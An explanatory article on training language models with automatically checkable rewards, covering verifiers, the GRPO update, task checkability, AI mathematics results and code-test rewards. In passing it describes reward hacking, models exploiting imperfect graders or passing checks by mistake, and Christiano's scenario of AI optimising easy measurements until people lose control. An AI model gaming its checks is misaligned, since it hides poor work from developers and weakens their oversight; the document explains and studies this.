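# How training on automatically checkable tasks shapes what AI is good at and what it is used for

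## How verifiable rewards work and what makes a task checkable

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a way to train language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. The model attempts a task, a program called a verifier checks the result, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that passed. The verifier may compare answers to mathematics problems with an answer key, run a suite of tests on software, or act as a proof checker, confirming that each step of a formal proof is valid.

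Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) coined the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in *Tülu 3*, the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The idea is older than the name. Nathan Lambert's textbook chapter *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* traces attempts to apply it to language models back to 2022, and identifies OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as the first successful deployments. The rest of the industry soon adopted the method.

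A program can grade a sum or a piece of code far more easily than it can grade a legal strategy or advice to a friend. This difference has prompted three claims about training on automatically checkable tasks. The first is that such training concentrates ability where programs can check answers. The second is that use and investment follow that ability. The third is that judgment-heavy work, whose quality competent people have to weigh, may dispute, or can see only much later, ends up underserved or badly served. Some of these claims could be true and others false. For example, skill gained on mathematics might carry over to everything else, and money might flow to coding simply because programmers' time is expensive.

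### Attempts, scores and updates

A language model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, developers feed it an enormous body of writing and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it assigns high probability to each next token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The model generates a response by drawing one token at a time at random, weighted by these probabilities, so asking the same question eight times will usually produce eight different attempts.

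Some of the eight answers may be better than others, and reinforcement learning uses that difference to train the model without showing it how to solve the problem. Lambert summarizes the cycle as sampling several answers to each of many questions, shifting the parameters towards the correct answers, and repeating the process with the same questions.

Helen Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, contrasts reinforcement learning with pretraining, a kind of imitation that pulls a model towards the patterns in human writing. In reinforcement learning, the model generates a chain of thought, a series of intermediate reasoning steps, and training makes chains that end in a right answer more likely and the others less likely. Toner expects imitation to tend towards human-level performance, while a system that learns from automatic checks can exceed it, as AlphaZero did at the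 board game Go.

### Two sources of reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) came before RLVR, and developers still use it heavily. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it relies on comparisons because people find it much easier to choose between two responses than to write an ideal one. In an example from their survey, models were asked who the president of South Africa is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The annotator preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that such positions change.

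From many such pairs developers fit a reward model, itself a language model with its last layer replaced, which gives each response a score *r*. The scores have to predict the choices people made:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The formula gives 50% when the scores are equal, 73% for a lead of 1, and 88% for a lead of 2. It uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves every prediction the same. A reward model can therefore rank answers to a question, but it has no score at which an answer counts as correct.

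The training then pursues this objective:

maximize the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the response, π the model in training and π_ref a frozen copy from before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ and equals zero when they are identical. The number β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. Liu and colleagues explain that the reward model is imperfect, and without the penalty the model in training may exploit its weaknesses instead of giving better answers.

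RLVR keeps the formula and replaces the learned score with a check:

maximize the average of v(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where v = 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert and colleagues set the reward for a correct answer to 10 instead of 1, based on pilot experiments, and kept the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

Lambert compares the two kinds of scoring. If a user asks for an explanation of opportunity cost, someone or something has to judge its clarity, accuracy and completeness. If the question is the sum of all primes below 20, a short script extracts the final number from the response and compares it with 77. The script does not check how the model reached its answer. For code, the verifier runs the program: a function for Fibonacci numbers has to return 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10. Many set-ups give a reward only if every test passes,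 and others give a reward in proportion to the number that pass.

Lambert recalls that the method was nearly named "RL with Ground Truth rewards" in *Tülu 3*. That name would have suited mathematics, where a problem usually has one answer to match, better than code, where many different programs can pass the same tests.

### One update, worked through

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common algorithm for turning these scores into changes in the model. Suppose the model makes 8 attempts at a problem and 2 are right. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25. The squared distance from the mean is 0.5625 for a right answer and 0.0625 for a wrong one. Over the eight attempts these average 0.1875, and the square root of that, 0.433, is the standard deviation. Each attempt then receives an "advantage", its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

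right answer: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73

wrong answer: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

The update raises the probability of every token in the two right attempts, with weight 1.73, and lowers the probability of every token in the six wrong ones, with weight 0.58. This method is crude, because a false step from which the model later recovered is reinforced as much as the insight that solved the problem. The habits that tend to accompany right answers become more common only over a great many attempts.

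The size of the push depends on how hard the problem is for the model at that moment:

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to punish |

If all 8 attempts fail or all 8 succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. The model therefore learns from a problem only while it solves it some of the time. At a 1% chance of success per attempt, about 92% of groups of eight contain no right answer. This fits Lambert's observation that reinforcement learning for reasoning seems to have become viable only with the leading models from about 2024 onwards. Weaker models may have had too few successes to reinforce.

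Lambert and colleagues used an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains an additional network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO instead uses the group's average reward as its estimate. Both algorithms reinforce attempts that score above the estimate.

### Cheap, exact checks and noisy graders

This kind of learning is slow and repetitive. Ordinary fine-tuning goes through its examples once or twice, while RLVR, according to Lambert, can go through the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times. How long training can last therefore depends on how much each check costs. Toner points out that if people have to grade every attempt, the number of attempts is limited by how many the developer can pay to have graded, and fewer people are qualified to grade harder tasks. When checking is automatic, the main limit is computing power.

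The *Tülu 3* training runs were small. Lambert and colleagues set the one for their 70-billion-parameter model to 400,000 attempts, and it took 60 hours on 48 graphics processors. A person who spent one minute on each answer would need about 6,700 hours, more than three years of full-time work.

A verifier's accuracy matters as much as its cost. If a problem is too hard for the model and all 8 of its attempts are wrong, an exact verifier leaves the model unchanged. A grader that wrongly passes one bad answer in ten would pass at least one of the 8 in 57% of such groups. When it passes exactly one, that answer receives an advantage of +2.65, more than a right answer earned in the example with two successes. This happens because dividing by the standard deviation stretches every group's scores to the same spread, whether the differences came from quality or from luck.

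Random grading errors partly cancel out over a long training run and mostly waste computing time, but consistent errors do not cancel. If a grader leans towards long answers, each round of training makes the answers longer. According to Lambert, early RLHF had a similar side effect, with responses growing longer for marginal gains in preference ratings.

Lambert and colleagues tested adding a reward model's scores to the verifier's. The verifier alone did better on school mathematics, and the combination made the average across all their tests noisier. When they lowered the penalty for drifting from the model's starting point, its average score usually fell, even though the rewards for mathematics were accurate. An answer key protects only the abilities it checks. Some verifiers are also prone to reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing what the reward was meant to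 encourage.

The finished *Tülu 3* models show the competence claim on a small scale. RLVR raised the 8-billion-parameter model's scores on the three skills it trained, from 84.3 to 87.6 on school word problems, from 42.0 to 43.7 on competition mathematics and from 81.1 to 82.4 on following precise instructions. The average across all tests rose only from 64.4 to 64.8. A rating of chat quality rose by a point, general knowledge fell by half a point and safety fell by 1.7 points. Differences this small could easily be chance, and the developers chose which version to publish by its scores on two of the trained skills, which inflates those scores. The 70-billion-parameter model, already at 93.5 on the word problems, did not improve on them.

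### What makes a task checkable

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei uses "asymmetry of verification" to describe how some tasks are much easier to check than to do. He proposes a "law" that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

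Wei breaks verifiability into five properties:

- Everyone agrees what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes no more than a few seconds.
- Many checks can run at the same time.
- The verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
- The check can rank solutions by degree instead of only passing or failing them.

Each of these properties affects the update worked through above. Without agreement on what counts as a good answer, there is no reward to assign. Speed and parallel checking determine how many attempts can be checked, and noise pushes the update in the wrong direction. Scoring degrees of success lets the model learn even when every attempt fails. If eight failed programs pass between zero and six of ten tests, their scores differ, and the model can learn from the differences.

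"Law" is a strong word for this, because Wei measures neither ease nor verifiability and so can't show that one is proportional to the other. His main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed. But he also observes that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties, and that a benchmark without them would be unlikely to catch on. His evidence therefore comes almost entirely from checkable tasks, so it doesn't show how much worse AI does on tasks that are harder to check.

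In *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy reaches a similar view by comparing AI with 1980s computing. He argues that the best predictor of which jobs computers would take over then was whether someone could specify the work as a fixed set of rules, as with typing or bookkeeping. For AI, he argues, it is whether a system can practise the work. Practice needs an environment that is resettable (a new attempt can begin), efficient (many attempts are possible) and rewardable (an automatic process can score each attempt). He expects AI to improve quickly at mathematics, code and puzzle-like tasks, and more slowly at creative and strategic tasks and those that combine real-world knowledge, context and common sense.

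Karpathy's first condition, that a task can be restarted, is missing from Wei's list. Even when a result is quick and indisputable, little can be learned from it if the situation never recurs. A negotiator learns within the hour whether the other side signed, but cannot go back and try a different opening on the same people.

Four tasks show how the conditions sort ordinary work:

| | Sudoku | Bug fix | Diet recommendation | Eulogy |
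|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on what is good | Complete | High, once someone has stated what the program should do | Fairly high: long-term health | Low: mourners want different things |
| Time to check one attempt | Under a second | Seconds or minutes | Years | Minutes to read, but the real audience hears it once |
| Many checks at once | Yes | Yes | Only by enrolling more people | Only with stand-in readers |
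| Fit between check and quality | Exact | As good as the tests | Loose: people stray from diets and differ in health | Poor for anything a program can count |
| Degrees of success | Number of rules satisfied | Share of tests passed | Size of the effect on health | Readers' rankings |
| Fresh start | Yes | Yes, by restoring the old code | No | For drafts, not for the funeral |

The sudoku meets every condition. The bug fix comes close, but a patch can pass every test and still break something that no test covers. The other two fail for different reasons. A diet either improves health or does not, but as Wei remarks, anyone can propose eating "only bison and broccoli" in a moment, while finding out whether it benefits a population would take years. Toner makes the same distinction with chemistry. Whether a certain reaction will yield a certain substance has a definite answer, but finding it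 requires a laboratory experiment. A poem that has to meet set constraints has no single right answer, but the constraints are easy to check.

The eulogy is somewhat like that poem. A program can confirm its length and check its names and dates against a list, but a dull eulogy would pass as easily as a moving one. More time or a better laboratory would help with checking the diet, but the eulogy needs a substitute for the mourners' judgment, and the training can be no better than that substitute.

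### When checking is the harder part

Checking an answer is sometimes no easier than producing it. Wei notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers more or less requires adding them again, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it.

*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a short forum post, gives an extreme example of a task where checking a solution is harder than producing one. The task is to write a program that halts, meaning one that finishes instead of running forever. Anyone can do it, since a single line that prints a word is enough, but no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it halts. The post argues that people expect checking to be easy because they think of equations and passwords. Those problems belong to NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so they don't show that checking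 is easy in general.

Readers disputed how much this matters in practice. One objected that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and that a customer who receives a program that might never halt can send it back and ask for one that obviously does. The reply was that reviewing looks easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error, and that it becomes hard when someone is looking for cases that will fool the checker.

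Training comes close to a search for wrong answers that the verifier accepts, even if no one intends any deception. Over hundreds of thousands of attempts, it reinforces whatever passes, including answers that pass by mistake. Developers can give zero reward to anything the verifier cannot confirm, but then sound work that is hard to confirm also earns nothing, and the model learns to prefer solutions that are easy to check.

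Preparation can make a task easier to check. One reader of the post gave the example of multiplying two large primes, which a computer can do almost instantly. Someone who sees only the product has to factor it to learn that it has exactly two prime factors, and that is very hard. If the producer also supplies the two primes, the check becomes trivial. An answer key does the same for a competition problem, and Wei adds that a set of tests with ample coverage does it for code. In both cases, someone does the hard work once, and every later check is easy. Half of the roughly 30,000 training prompts in *Tülu 3* were made checkable this way. Lambert and colleagues took ordinary instructions, added constraints from a fixed list of types, and wrote a checking function for each type.

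Whether a task is checkable therefore depends partly on whether people have built a way to check it, and they do that where they expect a return. This complicates the claim that investment follows competence, because the influence may have run equally in the other direction, from money to training. Toner lists automatic grading first among the reasons for the focus on mathematics and code, but she also mentions that coding was already lucrative and that AI companies are full of people who understand it.

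When a task has no answer key, developers can write a rubric (a list of weighted criteria) or use a model grader (a language model that marks another model's output). Toner thinks a model grader can mark almost anything, but with no guarantee that its marks match what people care about. She does not think the approach is hopeless, since people can sometimes judge work they couldn't produce. She calls herself a terrible designer, for example, but can still tell a professional logo from an amateur one.

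### Christiano's early warning

The worry that machine learning would favour whatever people can measure is older than RLVR. In March 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in *What failure looks like*, compared two tasks that sound alike. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and keep those that work. Trial and error can't teach them to help Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice, and whether her victory would help create the society he wants, which requires understanding why a piece of help would lead to a good outcome.

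Christiano also contrasted reducing reported crimes with reducing crime, and raising reported satisfaction with improving people's lives. Institutions already tend to pursue the measurable goal in each pair. He argued that machine learning would widen the gap because it lets people search through vast numbers of strategies for any goal that can be scored quickly. He feared a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which human deliberation about the future gradually loses influence to reasoning trained on easy measurements.

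RLVR is this kind of trial and error, but Christiano's essay is an argument without data. Of the two halves of the neglect claim, it is less about work that is underserved because models are poor at it than about the worse case, in which a system is very good at the wrong thing. Karpathy's list of verifiable targets includes such a case. Alongside mathematics and code, he lists the time people spend watching videos, which any program can count but which is weak evidence of whether the viewers were glad they watched.

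In the comments on the 2019 essay, Christiano explained that in his median outcome people avoid catastrophe, and that the essay described what he thought was most likely if they failed. The researcher Carl Shulman replied that he doubted the halfway state it described could last. He thought people with reasonably well-behaved AI would use it to build better AI and to undo damage such as the manipulation of users for clicks. If they had already lost the power to undo that damage, he thought they would go on to lose nearly all control over the future.

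Another objection to the competence claim is that developers could train reasoning on tasks with quick feedback and rely on transfer, the improvement of abilities they never trained, for tasks where feedback is slow or the right answer is disputed. Toner sees some transfer already, since models trained mainly on mathematics and code have learned to notice mistakes, backtrack and split a problem into parts, which should help with almost any task. Her best guess is that automatic grading will cover only a small proportion of what people want from AI, and that transfer will let developers train models for much of the rest with small, hand-made sets of examples. She does not know how small these sets can be. One set might be enough for a whole personal assistant, or developers might need separate sets for booking a flight, scheduling a meeting and preparing a briefing. If they need separate sets,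 AI would improve at each kind of judgment-heavy work only once someone thought its examples were worth paying for.

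## Mathematics: the field with the strongest automatic checks

Mathematics comes closer than almost any other subject to meeting the conditions that Jason Wei and Karpathy set out. Mathematicians rarely disagree for long about whether a proof is valid, a computer can check many answers in under a second, and a model can attempt the same problem as often as its developer likes. Three kinds of automatic check are in use, and a pass means something different in each:

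| Check | What the program does | What a pass certifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Compares the last number or expression with an answer key | The answer matches the key | Whether the reasoning was sound, and whether the key is right |
| Construction | Scores an object that the model produced, such as an arrangement of points | The object exists and has that score | Whether a better object exists |
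| Formal proof | Checks every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the formal statement means what people intended |

### Learning from an answer key

In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that it had trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, skipping the usual fine-tuning on worked examples. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the reward had two equally weighted parts. The accuracy part rewarded responses whose final answer, written in a set place such as a box, matched the answer key, or whose code passed a set of tests. The format part rewarded responses that put the reasoning and the answer in separately marked sections. DeepSeek used no reward model for these tasks because it had found that reward models tend to be exploited during large-scale training.

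At each of 10,400 steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. This is about thirteen times as many as in the 70-billion-parameter run in *Tülu 3*. DeepSeek tracked progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The success rate on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. (The latter figure was first reported as 71.0%, which *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeats.) Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised the success rate to 86.7%.

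This stage of training used no worked solutions, although the model's pretraining text surely contained many. As training went on, the model's responses grew longer, and it began to recheck its steps and try other approaches. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its reasoning.

R1-Zero also fits the claim that this training concentrates ability where answers can be checked. It was weak at writing and general question answering, and its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make the public model, R1, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning, ordinary writing tasks and reward models for helpfulness and safety. It used the preference rewards only in the last 400 steps of the final stage because it had found that more steps might lead to reward hacking. A reward for keeping to one language made the reasoning easier to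 read but slightly lowered performance.

### Searching for constructions

A check can also guide a search without any retraining. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, starts from a program and a scoring function that a person supplies. Language models receive earlier programs with their scores and propose changes. The system runs and scores each new program, then adds the promising ones to a pool that it uses to build the next prompts. Better programs accumulate in the pool while the models' parameters stay the same.

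One of AlphaEvolve's results concerns the kissing number, the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. On a flat table, six coins fit around a seventh. In three dimensions the number is 12. In 11 dimensions the best known arrangement had 592 spheres, and AlphaEvolve found one with 593.

Checking this takes very little mathematics. The arrangement is a list of 593 points with whole-number coordinates, and a program only has to confirm that no two points are closer together than the farthest point is from the centre. A laptop can compare all 175,528 pairs almost at once. The check proves that 593 spheres fit but doesn't rule out 594. Many mathematical problems involve finding the largest or smallest object of some kind, and these suit AlphaEvolve because it can use the score to determine which of two imperfect attempts is better.

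### From competition answers to research proofs

Most mathematical research aims at proofs, which have no answer key or natural score. The first problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, shows how checking a proof differs from checking an answer. It calls a line "sunny" if it is not parallel to the x-axis, the y-axis or the line x + y = 0, and asks how many sunny lines a certain arrangement of *n* lines can contain. The answer is 0, 1 or 3. Someone could guess this from small cases and get full credit if only the final answer were checked, but the olympiad's markers want an argument that holds for every *n*.

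An experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems that year without any tools, enough for a gold medal, and Google DeepMind reached the same standard. OpenAI's model offered no solution to the sixth problem, which its developers described to Scientific American as a step toward models that don't make things up. Checking only final answers can't have directly taught the model to write proofs, so the skill must have come from graders that can assess written proofs, from formal proof checking, or from transfer from other tasks.

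FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI, also uses answers that a program can check, but its problems are far harder. When Tier 4, its hardest level, launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores are not quite comparable, because the first was on the original 50 problems and the second was on a corrected set of 43, which Epoch AI describes in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). The corrections dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. They can't account for most of the rise in scores, but they show that experts also make mistakes in answer keys, and a program that checks answers against a faulty key repeats its mistakes.

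Answers to research problems with no known solution can't be checked against an answer key. In February 2026 OpenAI ran a model on the ten problems of First Proof, a challenge set by specialists in several fields. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that after experts commented, OpenAI thought at least five of its ten attempts were probably right, but one it had been confident about was wrong.

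### What a Lean proof guarantees

Lean can replace much of that expert reading. The author writes the theorem and its proof as code, and Lean checks that every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. An author who can't fill a gap can type "sorry", and Lean will accept the step with a warning. When OpenAI released ten proofs in August 2026, Quartz reported that none of them used "sorry" to skip a step.

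People still have to check what the proof assumes and what it states. Lean accepts any theorem entered as an axiom without checking its proof. According to Inc. Russia, the start-up Axiom Math published about 1.33 million lines of Lean in November 2026 that rely on three published theorems entered as axioms. If one of the three is false, or Axiom mistranslated it into Lean, the result may not hold even though Lean accepts every line.

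A formal statement can also differ from the intended one. Suppose someone wants to prove something about all primes but mistakenly writes a statement about all even primes greater than 2. There are no such primes, so Lean would accept a proof of any claim about them. Mistakes in real research are harder to see because they can be in definitions that build on other definitions.

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether a theory used throughout particle physics is mathematically sound. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Five physicists checked that the Lean version of the proof, about a million lines long, matched the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they endorsed the result while stating that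 they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language. They needed to understand only the statement that the code was meant to prove.

The other is the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. OpenAI published a solution in September 2026 as a paper and a Lean proof. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team then showed that the two do not match. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes that the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the Lean check verifies the theorem but not the proof in the paper.

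### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so roughly 9% led to results that OpenAI chose to publish. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results came from one fixed procedure and used, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 families and special cases for another 27%.

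The most celebrated result concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. It is equivalent to the claim that the zeta function is never zero where the real part of its input is above 1/2. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a region that narrows as the imaginary part grows. OpenAI's model ruled them out everywhere the real part is above 7/8, a result known as the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Another manuscript lowers the exponent for matrix multiplication from about 2.37 to 2.25. The number of operations needed to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices would then grow roughly as *n* to the power 2.25, though nobody has found a case where the new method is faster in practice.

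Most of the results had no complete formal proof at first. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counted Lean code for 127 of the 372 solved problems, about a third. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete certificate at 42%. OpenAI may have added formalizations between the two counts, or the counts may use different definitions. Leech and colleagues also said that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

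OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on it. The company also revised 14 others. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), and Lean catches errors like a wrong sign. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some of the unformalized proofs will contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Without them, outsiders can't tell which parts of mathematics are hard for the model.

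On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. He released 17 million lines of Lean but no conventional paper. The next day a group of independent mathematicians reported that several proof-checking programs had accepted every step. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all of these programs share unnoticed bugs. Alpöge says in the announcement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, that he guided the work to a promising starting point, after which Claude "far outpaced" him.

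These results support the claim that AI has become strongest where programs can check its work. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the methods to extend to anything that can definitely be tested, including the improvement of AI itself. The newsletter Understanding AI raises the possibility that a model could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still struggle to plan a wedding, because the ability needed for the proof may not transfer far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and code. The two predictions are compatible because a program can't definitively test a wedding plan.

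### New ability or better odds

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives a model abilities it lacked or makes it use existing ones more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts was right, a measure called pass@k. An invented example with two problems shows why the number of attempts matters:

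| | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per attempt on problem A | 30% | 90% |
| Chance per attempt on problem B | 1% | 0% |
| Average share solved with 1 attempt | 15.5% | 45% |
| Average share solved with 256 attempts | 96% | 50% |

After training, the model does far better when it gets only one attempt, but it can no longer solve problem B. This could happen because attempts at B rarely produced a correct answer for training to reinforce, while training on other problems kept changing the model.

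Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics, code and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems than the original models when each had one attempt, but fewer when each had tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems on one mathematics benchmark before training than after it. In another experiment, training raised the success rate on a single attempt at the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the success rate within 256 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, the original model could already solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could.

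A model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right number, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The original model had at least one sound argument for 24 of the 25 school word problems they inspected, and for five of six AIME problems. These samples are small, but the result for code is harder to attribute to luck, because a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by chance.

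The experiments used much smaller models than R1-Zero, and Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would change the outcome. A team at Nvidia argued in *ProRL* (2025) that it would. After more than 2,000 training steps on a wide mix of tasks, their small model solved some problems that its starting version could not solve no matter how many attempts it had.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes another method, which finds problems at the edge of a model's ability, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. Success rates rose with both one attempt and 256 attempts per problem, across three families of models. This only partly answers Yue and colleagues, who had already found that a model can learn new patterns of reasoning by imitating a stronger one. The new ability may have come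 from the teacher, with reinforcement learning making it reliable.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that randomly generated text would include a correct solution after an astronomical number of attempts. If training raises the chance of finding a proof from one in a billion to one in two, most people would call that a new ability, even though the model could already have produced the proof. The results of late 2026 show that AI systems can produce proofs that nobody had written down, but not how much of this ability comes from RLVR, because the systems also had larger pretrained models, long computing time and, in Alpöge's case, a mathematician's guidance.

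Whether a model succeeds reliably or only rarely matters more outside mathematics. With Lean, a developer can generate a thousand attempts at a proof and have the computer find one that works, so a model that rarely succeeds is nearly as useful as a reliable one. Someone who wants a eulogy has no such check and would have to read all thousand attempts to find a good one.

### Choosing problems, judging importance and explaining

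A proof checker such as Lean does not check whether a problem was worth solving or whether someone had already solved it. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, replied that "open" there means only that he does not know of a solution. The model had found existing papers that Bloom had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

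AI may have begun to choose problems as well. Some questions in the October release were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians suggested the model had come up with them, rather than anyone at OpenAI. OpenAI did not reply when Scientific American asked about this. Even if the mathematicians are right, we don't know whether the model chooses good problems. Mowshowitz, who thinks the release is a very big deal, says nobody can yet show that AI is better than people at making conjectures.

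Judgments of importance vary too. The release apparently settles 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but Leech and colleagues point out that AI models produced that ranking. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his area and found only seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Edward Witten, who helped write the official Yang–Mills problem, called OpenAI's proof a "very important milestone" but doubts it will change how physicists work.

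The strongest complaints are about how the texts explain the mathematics. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the October texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who opened the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was more positive and found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had already warned that using open problems to test models could close lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding.

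Training that rewards only correctness would be expected to produce bad explanations, and R1-Zero's unreadable reasoning is an earlier example. But haste could also be the cause, since OpenAI released hundreds of papers at once and has promised better exposition in future. The quasi-Riemann proof, which people had edited for readability, fared better. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported less than two weeks after the proof's release that experts had made sense of it.

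The proof of the full hypothesis will take longer to understand. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026 that people prize such problems partly because solving them seems to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. Alpöge believes that his proof contains such ideas and that others will soon simplify it greatly. Mathematicians expect to spend months going through its 17 million lines to find out whether he is right.

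## Software: code that passes its tests

Unlike a Lean proof, which covers every case its theorem describes, a test suite covers only the cases someone thought to write down. *Research Update* (2025), by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, includes the tests for a function that cuts a piece out of a text. In one test, the function must return the second of three emoji, a slice of pizza. The 26 tests also cover cases such as empty text, negative positions and words in Hindi and Chinese. A computer can run them all almost instantly, but they leave out nearly every text a person could type. They also can't show whether another programmer could follow the code, whether it suits the design of the rest of the project, or whether anyone needed the function.

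### From issue to reward

AI developers get ready-made coding tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. A user of a project reports a problem, called an issue. A programmer proposes a change, called a pull request, which often includes new tests. The project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the official version. *SWE-bench*, released in 2023, turned 2,294 such issues from 12 Python projects into a benchmark.

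One issue concerned the log-in code of Django, a toolkit for building websites. When someone tried to log in without a username, Django searched its database anyway. The human fix added two lines that stop the attempt if the username or password is missing. A training task built from this issue would work as follows:

1. The model receives the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix. It does not see the tests.
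2. The model reads the files, edits them and submits its change, called a patch.
3. A program applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. The first set failed on the old code and should pass if the patch fixes the issue. The second set already passed and should still pass.
4. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

The second set matters in this case. If Django finds no username in the usual place, it looks for whatever the site uses instead, such as an email address. The two new lines have to come after this step. A patch that put them earlier would stop the needless database search but lock out everyone who logs in by email. A test of email log-ins would catch the mistake.

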